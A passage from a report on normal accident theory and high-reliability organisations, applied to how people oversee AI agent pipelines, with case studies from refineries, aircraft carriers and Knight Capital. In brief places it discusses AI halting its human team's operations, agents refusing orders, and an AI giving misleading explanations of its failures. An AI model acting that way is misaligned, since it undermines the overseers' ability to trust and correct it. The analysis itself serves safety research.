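|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, agencies with a single goal | Universities, military expeditions |

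These positions reflect Perrow's judgment, and others may rate the same systems differently. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book on a US patient-safety website, rates many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled. Its test for complexity is whether any single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do.

A system's position on the chart can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart with separation rules and narrow routes. Perrow says that nearly all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear, more loosely coupled or both.

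Many people feared that date errors in the year 2000 would make computers fail everywhere at once. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded from this that his theory suits single systems whose parts have fixed connections, such as one aircraft or one plant, and that these systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. Someone who rates a company's agents therefore has to decide where the system ends. Three agents that share a database may form one tightly coupled system, while a fourth that receives a weekly report from them may barely be part of it.

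### Who should make decisions

Perrow thinks complexity and tight coupling call for opposite ways of organising authority. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because a fast process with a fixed order of steps leaves no time for discussion, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But in a complex system, only the operators closest to the parts can make sense of an unexpected interaction, so they need the freedom to act on what they see. He considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be both centralised and decentralised. High-reliability researchers argue that shared training and goals make this possible.

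Perrow found fairly consistently that risky systems were too centralised, and he attributed this to the preferences of designers and managers. He acknowledged that immediate central responses had advantages, and he saw no clear way out of the dilemma except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

An agent pipeline presents the same choice. A central rule that halts every agent at the first sign of trouble works quickly, but its author has to know in advance what trouble will look like. An engineer who works with one agent every day may notice that its output has become odd, but she may not have the authority to stop the other agents or know what stopping them would do.

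### When a safety device is one more part

A safety device is also a component that can break, connects to other components, and gives operators one more reading to interpret. The light at Three Mile Island did all three. The political scientist Scott Sagan goes further, arguing that backups can do more harm than good. They make a system more complex, encourage each worker to assume that someone else will catch a problem, and tempt managers to run the system faster because it seems safe.

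Williams and Yampolskiy apply the point to tools that explain what an AI system is doing. They argue that an AI that only reports a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason for it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers gave a simulated household robot a module that explained its failures in plain language. The module was correct about 90 per cent of the time, its mistakes fell into closely related categories, and inexperienced users became better at correcting the robot. So a tool that is sometimes wrong can still help, provided its errors are small or its users know when to doubt it.

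The theory is easier to apply by asking whether a safety measure adds or removes a connection. Rules that keep aircraft apart remove connections. Moving a nuclear plant's spent fuel away from the reactor would also remove connections, and Perrow recommends it because there is no engineering reason to keep the two together. A second AI model that checks an agent's work adds a connection. It may catch many of the agent's mistakes, but if both rely on the same faulty database, it can confidently approve an error.

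### Measuring complexity in oil refineries

For decades, most of the evidence for the theory came from case studies. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports that very few people had tested it since 1984. The main exception is a group of studies by Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University, who compared US oil refineries.

In his doctoral research, completed in 2000, he treated a refinery as a set of processing units linked by pipes. At certain points, or nodes, operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity is the largest number of different states in which the whole refinery could be:

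C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of parameter k at node j of unit i, and the formula multiplies these numbers together for the whole plant. A node with three parameters, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Two such nodes together have 729 states, and ten have about 206 trillion.

He rated coupling by type of production, classing continuous processes as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch processes as more loosely coupled. He applied these ratings to 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, summarises his finding that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

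This supports the theory, but less directly than it first appears. The index rises with every parameter that operators monitor, whether or not the parts interact. Ten nodes in a straight line get the same score as ten nodes connected by feedback loops, so the index partly measures size, which matters little to Perrow. A larger refinery also has more pipes and valves that can leak, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for size cannot show whether accidents rise with complexity or with size. The outcome is also broad, since many releases and fires presumably come from ordinary component failures, which the theory is not meant to explain.

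Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's financial resources and its record of accidental releases. He suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, a coupling rating can go out of date without any change to the equipment. For example, a company that halves the number of people who review its agents' work has tightened the coupling, even if the software is unchanged.

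### An experiment with office lights

Sammarco wanted a measure of complexity for computer systems that designers could calculate before anyone wrote the code. His test case was a simulated controller for office lights. It adjusts the lamps to the daylight, switches to another setting when the room has been empty for a while, and lets people override it with push-buttons.

He drew the controller's requirements as a network of points and arrows, where each arrow means that one variable depends on another. He calculated 15 measures from this network. Some count the arrows that enter or leave a point. Others use cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a network, which equals e − n + 2 for a network with e arrows and n points. Four points in a line have three arrows and a score of 1. Adding four arrows between the same points raises the score to 5. A line of a hundred points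 still scores 1, so this measure fits Perrow's idea of complexity much better than the refinery index does.

Thirty-two volunteers used two versions of the controller, one more complex than the other, in the same three scenarios. They rated each version's predictability, observability and usability from 1 to 5, and Sammarco combined their ratings with observers' notes. The table shows the range of median scores across the three scenarios.

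| Quality | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.42 to 2.64 | 4.38 to 4.95 |
| Observability | 3.79 to 4.14 | 4.38 to 5.00 |
| Usability | 3.75 to 4.04 | 4.25 to 4.67 |

Complexity harmed predictability most. People could still see fairly well what the lights were doing, but they had much more trouble predicting what the lights would do next. On five of the 15 measures, higher complexity went with lower ratings. A form of cyclomatic complexity had the strongest correlation, at 0.54, and the other four ranged from 0.27 to 0.32.

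This experiment is the closest counterpart to human-factors experiments on automation, because the same people did the same tasks while the complexity changed. However, the volunteers only gave their impressions and did not have to notice or stop faults. Someone who finds a system unpredictable may still catch its failures. The experiment also used only one system, most of the volunteers had technical jobs, and it measured three signs of complexity but none of coupling.

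Sammarco left out four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks, ratings that contradicted the observers' notes. The decision is defensible, but it may have widened the gap between the two versions' ratings a little, since people who give everything top marks report no difference between versions.

### Objections to the theory

Hopkins (1999) argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers, and that it lacks criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. The refinery and lighting studies are a partial answer, and Perrow praised an early study of chemical plants for measuring both properties effectively. But researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure. The refinery index grows with the size of a plant, while cyclomatic complexity need not, so the two could rank the same pair of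 systems in opposite orders.

Hopkins also argues that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow concedes much of this. He writes that the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not really system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He replies that the theory predicts that system accidents will be rare, since several failures have to coincide in just the right way.

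He similarly argues that a short list of catastrophes, of any kind, can leave out a much longer list of near misses. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable.

This objection matters less for judging how hard a system is to oversee than it does for the theory of accidents. Most failures an overseer meets will be ordinary, such as a wrong figure in a database. Even that error may be much harder to trace through six interacting agents than through one, so complexity could make oversight harder even if true normal accidents almost never happen.

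The theory may also explain accidents too easily after they happen. Every nuclear plant of the period was complex and tightly coupled, and most ran for decades without a meltdown. Perrow criticises accident investigators for a version of this mistake. If they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both but no accident. The refinery studies avoided this by rating a whole sample of plants and comparing their accident records, which is their main advantage over the case studies.

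Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and added two factors to Perrow's theory, the limits of people's reasoning and the interests of groups within organisations. He found, for example, that these interests made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents. Perrow welcomed the additions as a development of his theory, but Hopkins argues that they replace it. The disagreement matters in practice because, if group interests cause most of the trouble, a diagram of the system's connections will leave out the main cause.

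### Applications to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure for rating AI systems begins with a list of "targets", the things that the AI's output can affect. For each target, the assessor estimates how much damage a hostile person in control of the AI could do. The assessor also rates whether people could step in before an accident, based on how long an output takes to have an effect, how visible the state of the system is, how often somebody looks at it, and how easily that person can correct a failure. These four factors are close to the conditions of observation and intervention.

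Coupling and complexity then determine the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The categories are deliberately coarse because Williams and Yampolskiy think finer ones would probably be arbitrary. But a single combined rating doesn't show whether it results from complexity or coupling. A dam and a university would both be rated medium, although the dam's operators need more time and the university's need a better understanding of what is going on. An assessor would do better to record complexity and coupling separately.

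One worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its movement around the home has moderate coupling and complexity, so the risk is medium. The cleanliness of the floor has loose coupling and linear interactions, so the risk is low. Williams and Yampolskiy expected at most a few hundred dollars of damage. After they wrote this, a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. The two admit in a footnote that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible. Even a careful assessment of a household appliance had missed an interaction between the machine and its surroundings.

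They rate autonomy separately, on a scale from 0 to 3, and give the vacuum cleaner a 0. It would rate much higher by the definition used for agents, because it cleans for long periods without anyone approving its actions. Their scale instead describes the kind of software, from a simple rule at level 0 to a human-like intelligence with its own motives at level 3. Their autonomy ratings are therefore unsuitable for testing whether unsupervised systems are harder to oversee.

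For any system with medium or higher risk, they recommend reducing complexity around the AI and adding central control. Reducing complexity follows from Perrow's theory. Adding central control is doubtful for systems that are complex but loosely coupled, because Perrow would leave decisions in those systems to the people closest to the work.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They considered the systems of the time highly complex but not tightly coupled, since few products passed one model's output to another, and they expected the coupling to tighten. It has since done so as agent pipelines have spread. They also added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties. Almost anyone can obtain an AI model, unlike a nuclear reactor, and a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy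 and may fail in unfamiliar settings.

Their case for complexity rests partly on the size of a single model, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This stretches Perrow's concept of complexity, which concerns how parts affect one another, whereas a large model is one part whose inner workings are obscure. Complex interactions and obscure parts both make a system harder to understand, but an engineer can run an obscure model in a simple arrangement, with one input, one output and a person who checks the result.

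In their machine translation example, older programs worked in several stages, and developers checked the result of each one, which stopped errors from reaching the next stage. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checkpoints. Splitting a task among several components can therefore make oversight easier if the components run in sequence and someone can inspect the work between them. It is more likely to make oversight harder if the components share a memory or send work back to one another.

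Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling between a language model and a self-driving car with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. The screen adds a pause, but this improves oversight only if the user can find out something useful during it, and a driver in traffic probably cannot. They also write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow does not classify it as a system accident.

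Williams and Yampolskiy based their ratings on their own judgment, and Bianchi and colleagues argued by analogy. Neither group compared the ratings with a record of failures. Reid and colleagues' 2025 work on office agents also presents an argument without measurements.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent application of Perrow's theory that also argues from past disasters but challenges part of the theory. It agrees with Perrow that safety belongs to the whole system, so good test results for a model do not establish that a product containing it is safe. One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that one of the plane's subsystems had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots did not learn of the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

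However, Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that such catastrophes result from interactions nobody could have foreseen. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Three Mile Island, one of the disasters they list, partly supports both views. Three of its four failures had happened before, so the organisation had been warned about them, but the designers had not foreseen the combination. An assessor who wants to cover both possibilities would need to diagram how the components affect one another and find out which faults staff had already reported and what managers did about them.

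## Judging the organisation that does the overseeing

Suppose two companies install the same agent pipeline, with the same settings and three people to supervise it. In the first company, the three have worked with the pipeline since its trial run, keep a list of its odd outputs and may stop it without asking anyone. The second company gives the job to whoever is on shift, and they have to find a manager before they can stop the pipeline. The two pipelines would get almost identical ratings for autonomy, complexity and coupling, but the first company will probably notice more failures and correct them sooner. It has greater oversight capacity, meaning that its people, training, rules and habits equip it better to supervise this system.

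The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier did fieldwork at five nuclear plants. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), she reports that workers at some plants often adjusted the rules informally, while those at others rarely did. She traces the difference to how each plant had organised its work. Her findings suggest that a diagram of a plant's equipment is a poor guide to how people will run it, though they don't establish which plants were safer.

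### Carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Its members included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the former physicist Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, a specialist in organisational behaviour. They first studied US air traffic control, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations because each ran a hazardous, complex operation with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

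For the carrier study, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how the tower launches and recovers aircraft. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe how cables across the deck catch a landing aircraft's hook, and how crews have to set four arresting-gear engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, while one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the end of the deck.

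Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand. Two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words and react when something departs from the routine. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million.

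However, the crews did not write down wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell how many mistakes the listeners caught, or how much of the record is due to the teams setting the engines correctly in the first place.

Authority on an aircraft carrier doesn't always follow rank. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck must halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The ship keeps a steep formal hierarchy throughout, yet people from different units plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing and negotiating. This is some evidence against Perrow's view that an organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at once.

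The crew is young, and almost all of it changes every 40 months or so, so the Navy trains people constantly. Nearly everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving petty officers carry much of the knowledge from ship to ship. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover even helps, because newcomers question procedures that a settled crew would stop noticing. But when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparations to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

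Air traffic control was a calmer case. Few controllers leave, their equipment seldom changes, and rules such as a five-mile gap between aircraft keep operations well within safe limits. According to Bourrier, the group was most struck that people in all its cases, including Diablo Canyon, kept doubting whether their existing policies and practices were good enough.

### Five principles

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the case studies into five principles, which Weick and Sutcliffe then popularised in a book for managers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises them for AI developers in a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The table pairs each principle with a practice from the carriers.

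| Principle | What people do | Practice on a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study small errors and near misses, and distrust long quiet periods | Written guidelines record past errors as actions to avoid |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for several explanations of an odd event | New officers challenge procedures that experienced petty officers defend |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening now | Up to a dozen people listen to the settings for each landing |
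| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to recover from errors that nobody planned for | Most officers know several jobs besides their own and can take over in an emergency |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | A junior sailor can halt flight operations |

Any company can claim to follow these principles, so an assessor should ask for events and dates, such as when a junior person last stopped the system and what happened to that person afterwards.

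A judgement about the overseeing organisation may also go out of date quickly. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced underneath a Japanese training ship and sank it. The sonar operator and another technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) presents this as a high-reliability culture that broke down within hours.

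Constant drilling can preserve steps that no longer serve a purpose. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts describes a gun drill in which nobody could tell an inspecting officer what one step was for, until a First World War veteran recognised it as holding the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations also preserve obsolete steps. She adds that the original research covered units within larger organisations, and that these units did not necessarily represent the whole. For example, a ship with good flight operations may not have good navigation.

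### Sagan's near misses and the Berkeley reply

Perrow and the Berkeley group agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but disagree about how far a well-run organisation can make up for them. Sagan compared their theories directly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of US nuclear weapons. According to a review in a military health journal, he tested both theories against the Cuban missile crisis, the North American early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland.

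Sagan found records of dangerous incidents in formerly classified archives on American nuclear forces. These forces had looked like a success for the high-reliability view because their crews were disciplined and heavily trained and had never set off a weapon by accident. Yet lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown into the Soviet warning net. Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his aircraft. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led some pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under attack.

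Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts a danger that did not require anyone to make a mistake. When the Cuban missile crisis alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base stood ready for a test launch. Even if the test crews and alert crews all followed their procedures correctly, a routine launch could have looked to the Soviet Union like the start of a war.

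The obstacles to learning that Sagan found are especially hard to reconcile with the high-reliability view. They included cover-ups, and some bomber crashes were left out of the official histories. An organisation cannot study its near misses if its members have a reason to hide them. Sagan also maintains that the common sense of individuals deserves more credit than the safeguards for the absence of war.

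The Berkeley group's position was more modest than Sagan's contrast between "optimists" and "pessimists" suggests. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan acknowledges that the group's theorists do not naively expect people to be perfectly rational. Rochlin worried that the label "high reliability" implied an absolute standard, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The group meant only that these organisations managed a dangerous technology unusually well. It deliberately chose cases that it expected to have the right properties, Bourrier explains, and did not draw a large sample to find out how common such organisations were.

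Sagan's evidence can support either side. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that one reader will see how lucky the country was, and another how well the system withstood trouble. Even his point about common sense is ambiguous, because a radar operator who doubts an alarm and checks it is doing what the high-reliability researchers recommend. The organisation deserves credit only if it trained and encouraged its operators to do this, and a count of near misses doesn't show whether it did.

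A clean record is weak evidence of good oversight. An assessor learns more by finding out how each near miss ended, and whether it would have ended the same way with a different person on duty.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson is an engineer who studies system safety. She and her co-authors think both camps confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant may reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is safe but produces nothing.

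Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999:

1. The lander unfolded its legs during the descent.
2. The movement produced brief false signals in the leg sensors. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal.
3. The onboard software took the signals to mean that the lander had touched down, as its specification told it to.
4. The software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed.

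The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified. The designers had missed an interaction between them, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Perrow comes close to this idea, but his normal accidents still begin with parts that fail. On this reading, the high-reliability researchers assume that nothing will go wrong if every person and part performs reliably.

The distinction applies to overseers as well as to agents. A team that answers every approval request within its target time is reliable in the engineering sense, regardless of which requests it approves. Testing each agent separately and counting how often it completes its task also measures reliability, and the lander's software would have scored perfectly on such a test.

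The same criticism applies to overlapping checks. Leveson and colleagues accept that a second check helps when components fail independently and at random. For example, if a sailor misreads a dial, the listener on the next deck is unlikely to misread it at the same moment. But a second check does little against a design error that affects both checks. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on a backup seal in the shuttle's booster rocket, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

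They also question the freedom to act that the Berkeley group admired. A junior sailor can safely halt a landing because the aircraft can fly round again over an almost empty sea. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping one agent in a pipeline may be similarly dangerous. If the agent has recorded a payment but not yet sent it, other agents may continue working from a false record. Letting anyone stop the system is a good idea only if the designers have made stopping safe.

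Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the Berkeley group chose loosely coupled cases. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors, limited handovers and plenty of space between aircraft. Aircraft carriers in peacetime have slack too, since they can delay or divert flights. If so, the design deserves some of the credit that the Berkeley group gave to people, and the group's cases don't show that good organisation can make a system safe when it is both complex and tightly coupled.

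The group also studied only organisations with good records, so a practice they all share might be just as common among organisations that have disasters. Aircraft carriers are the strongest case, because Rochlin and colleagues watched people work fast with little margin for error, and saw the risks rise when training was short. But they observed only one ship and had no comparison group.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

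The organisations the group studied had advantages that many users of AI agents lack. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues reply that avoiding accidents is relatively easy for anyone who knows that much.

**Stable technology.** Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in 75. But those changes were large. The angled deck and the jet aircraft each forced crews to relearn how to launch, land and park planes without a manual. So the practices can survive new technology if it arrives slowly enough. A company that rents an AI model may get a new version several times a year, and each version can fail in ways that the last one did not. The people supervising AI agents may therefore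 stay in their jobs and still find that the system they learned to supervise has changed, whereas new carrier crews take over work that is much the same.

**Operators who know the system.** No sailor knows every task on a carrier, and the knowledge is spread among people who talk to each other all day. The Navy once tried to install a computer system on the Carl Vinson that needed nearly complete information about how the ship worked. Rochlin and colleagues considered this almost impossible without a special effort to collect the information, because so little of it was written down. The people who supervise an agent pipeline may know their own business well, but nobody knows a large model's behaviour as thoroughly as an experienced crew knows its arresting gear.

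**Long experience and time to learn from near misses.** AI agents have an advantage here because they may repeat a task thousands of times a day and can log every attempt, including the small errors that carrier crews never wrote down. But unlike a bad landing, which is obvious at once, a plausible wrong figure may go unnoticed for months. The log helps only if somebody has the time and knowledge to recognise a near miss in it.

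Oversight is easier when an organisation has few goals that compete with safety. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but most organisations are under pressure to deliver. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. Companies often adopt agents to save time, so a supervisor who keeps stopping the agents works against that goal.

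Leveson and colleagues found only one organisation that had clearly managed to put safety first in everything it did, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. SUBSAFE deals only with keeping submarines watertight and helping them recover from flooding. In 45 years, the Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme to hull failure. The narrow scope helps because flooding never serves any other mission goal. A company could copy this by choosing one outcome that must never happen, such as the loss of its customer records, and reserving its strictest training and checks for preventing it.

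### Early proposals for AI

Dietterich concludes from the research that developers should design the people and the AI together as one high-reliability organisation, that organisations should not use AI where they cannot achieve high reliability, and that AI systems should monitor their human teams for signs of trouble.

Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with face recognition by the police in South Wales. In 15 deployments at public events, the system correctly flagged 234 people who had outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alerts were wrong. He doesn't know the force's procedures, but he can imagine it coping if staff check every alert and look for patterns in the errors. He also considers a US proposal to add face recognition to police body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed cannot calmly check an alert that is probably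 false, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine an organisation that would solve this.

The software could be equally accurate and autonomous in both settings, but the officer on the street has less time and fewer colleagues to help, so capacity needs its own rating.

In his third lesson, Dietterich would let the AI halt operations when it detects complacency, overconfidence or hubris in the team. This is harder to accept than the first two lessons because the monitor, like any added safety device, could itself go wrong, and a team that got mostly false alarms from it would learn to ignore it.

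Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, apply the five principles to the agents themselves. For a group of coding agents, they propose the following changes:

- For preoccupation with failure, developers give the highest reward when the whole program runs, and reduce or drop rewards for individual steps.
- For reluctance to simplify, an agent has to run its code before it commits a change.
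- For sensitivity to operations, several agents examine the critical parts of the code, for example by debating them.
- For commitment to resilience, a separate agent finds and corrects bugs.
- For deference to expertise, a subordinate agent may refuse an order from the head agent if the task is unsafe or it lacks the right tools.

Running the code first is sensible and adds little complexity. The first proposal fits its principle badly, because an agent that makes several errors and then recovers would earn the full reward. The last three create more exchanges between agents, which people may have to keep track of. Letting agents refuse orders also gives them more discretion, so a measure meant to improve reliability could raise both the autonomy and complexity ratings.

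Xian and colleagues caution that a group of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of a human organisation, partly because agents do not keep to their assigned roles consistently over long exchanges. They also estimate, from judgment rather than measurement, how much monitoring different systems need and why. A fixed workflow that turns text into spreadsheet entries needs little, an airline's customer-service assistant needs a moderate amount, and a specialised or general-purpose agent needs a lot. They attribute the heavy monitoring to autonomy for the specialised agent and to the number of capabilities for the general-purpose one.

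Neither proposal includes an experiment, and there still appears to be no direct evidence that high-reliability practices help people oversee AI agents. Experience in other fields is a reason for caution. *Safety III*, a paper critical of high-reliability practices in health care, reports limited progress in reducing preventable harm to patients since 1999, outside a few targeted areas. That could mean the practices don't work in hospitals or that hospitals never fully adopted them. Even in air traffic control, one of the original cases, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between the theory and what people do.

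A fairly simple direct test would have two groups of similar people supervise the same pipeline. Only one group would be trained in the pipeline's known failures, allowed to halt it and required to log small errors. The experimenters would plant faults and record how many each group caught, and how quickly.

### Rating capacity before anything goes wrong

High-reliability organisations are usually defined by their accident records, so the definition can't help predict those records. An assessor has to rate what people know and do before an accident happens. The following questions are based on the four conditions of oversight, with one more on learning.

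| What to rate | Question | Sign of high capacity | Sign of low capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How well do the overseers know this version of the system? | They have practised on its known failures | They trained on an earlier version, or only on the manual |
| Observation | Who looks at the work while it is going on? | Several people, who check different things | One person, who sees only the final request |
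| Control | Who can restrict the system's tools or tasks? | The people who watch it | A department that rarely sees it |
| Intervention | When did someone last stop it, and what followed? | A recent stop, with no penalty for a false alarm | Nobody remembers one, or the person got into trouble |
| Learning | What happens to errors that someone catches in time? | Staff record and discuss them | Staff correct them and move on |

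The answers apply only to one system and one workload. Carrier units normally work below full capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails. If a company asks the same three people to supervise ten pipelines instead of one, it has less capacity to oversee each one, even though its training and rules haven't changed.

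## Testing the ratings on incidents from earlier automated systems

An assessor can test ratings like these on failures that investigators have already explained. Official accounts describe the failures of several older automated systems in detail, sometimes minute by minute, so the assessor can work out how each system would have been rated the day before it failed. Most of these systems used no AI, but the people who had to supervise them were unable to do so.

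### How to code an incident

To keep hindsight out, an assessor rates the design first and reads the story of the accident last:

1. Pick a moment just before the event. List the system's parts, the connections between them and anything they share, and decide where the system ends.
2. Rate autonomy. It is low if a person approves every consequential action, medium if a person approves some actions or has to watch them all, and high otherwise. Note separately how much discretion the system has over how to do its task.
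3. Rate complexity with Perrow's signs, such as feedback loops and shared connections, but leave out the two that overlap with poor oversight, indirect information and limited understanding.
4. Rate coupling. Find out how quickly a fault would spread, whether anyone could pause the process, and what spare capacity there was.
5. Read what happened, and record which conditions of oversight failed: knowledge, observation, control or intervention.
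6. Ask whether an approval step would have prevented the harm, and whether a missing connection or more slack would have.

If autonomy is the main problem, step 5 should mostly find failures of control, and step 6 should suggest that requiring approval would have helped. If complexity and coupling are the main problem, the other three conditions should fail more often, and step 6 should suggest that an extra approval would have changed little.

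### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The router took a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had previously done this job, with a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, engineers wrote code for a new trading programme and reused the flag that had switched Power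 Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed that the eighth still had the old code.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the flag on the eighth started Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

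The router rates high on autonomy because nobody approved the child orders, but it had practically no discretion. Its complexity was moderate. The servers did the same job in parallel, but one flag had two meanings, and one function relied on a counter that engineers had moved to suit another function. Coupling was very tight because there was no automatic limit between the router and the market.

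Observation failed before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring tool did not show each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

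Control was also weak. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The engineers also lacked the knowledge to intervene well. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the flag started Power Peg on those as well.

A person could not have approved 1,500 trades a second, and each trade would have looked ordinary. The SEC suggests that a second technician could have reviewed the installation, and that a cap on the firm's total exposure could have blocked further orders. Supporters of the autonomy view can fairly cite the cap, since it restricts what the software may do on its own. But the incident also offers support for the complexity view, because the flag would have had no old code to start if the firm had deleted the dead code in 2003.

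### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, investigated together and released their findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the documents.

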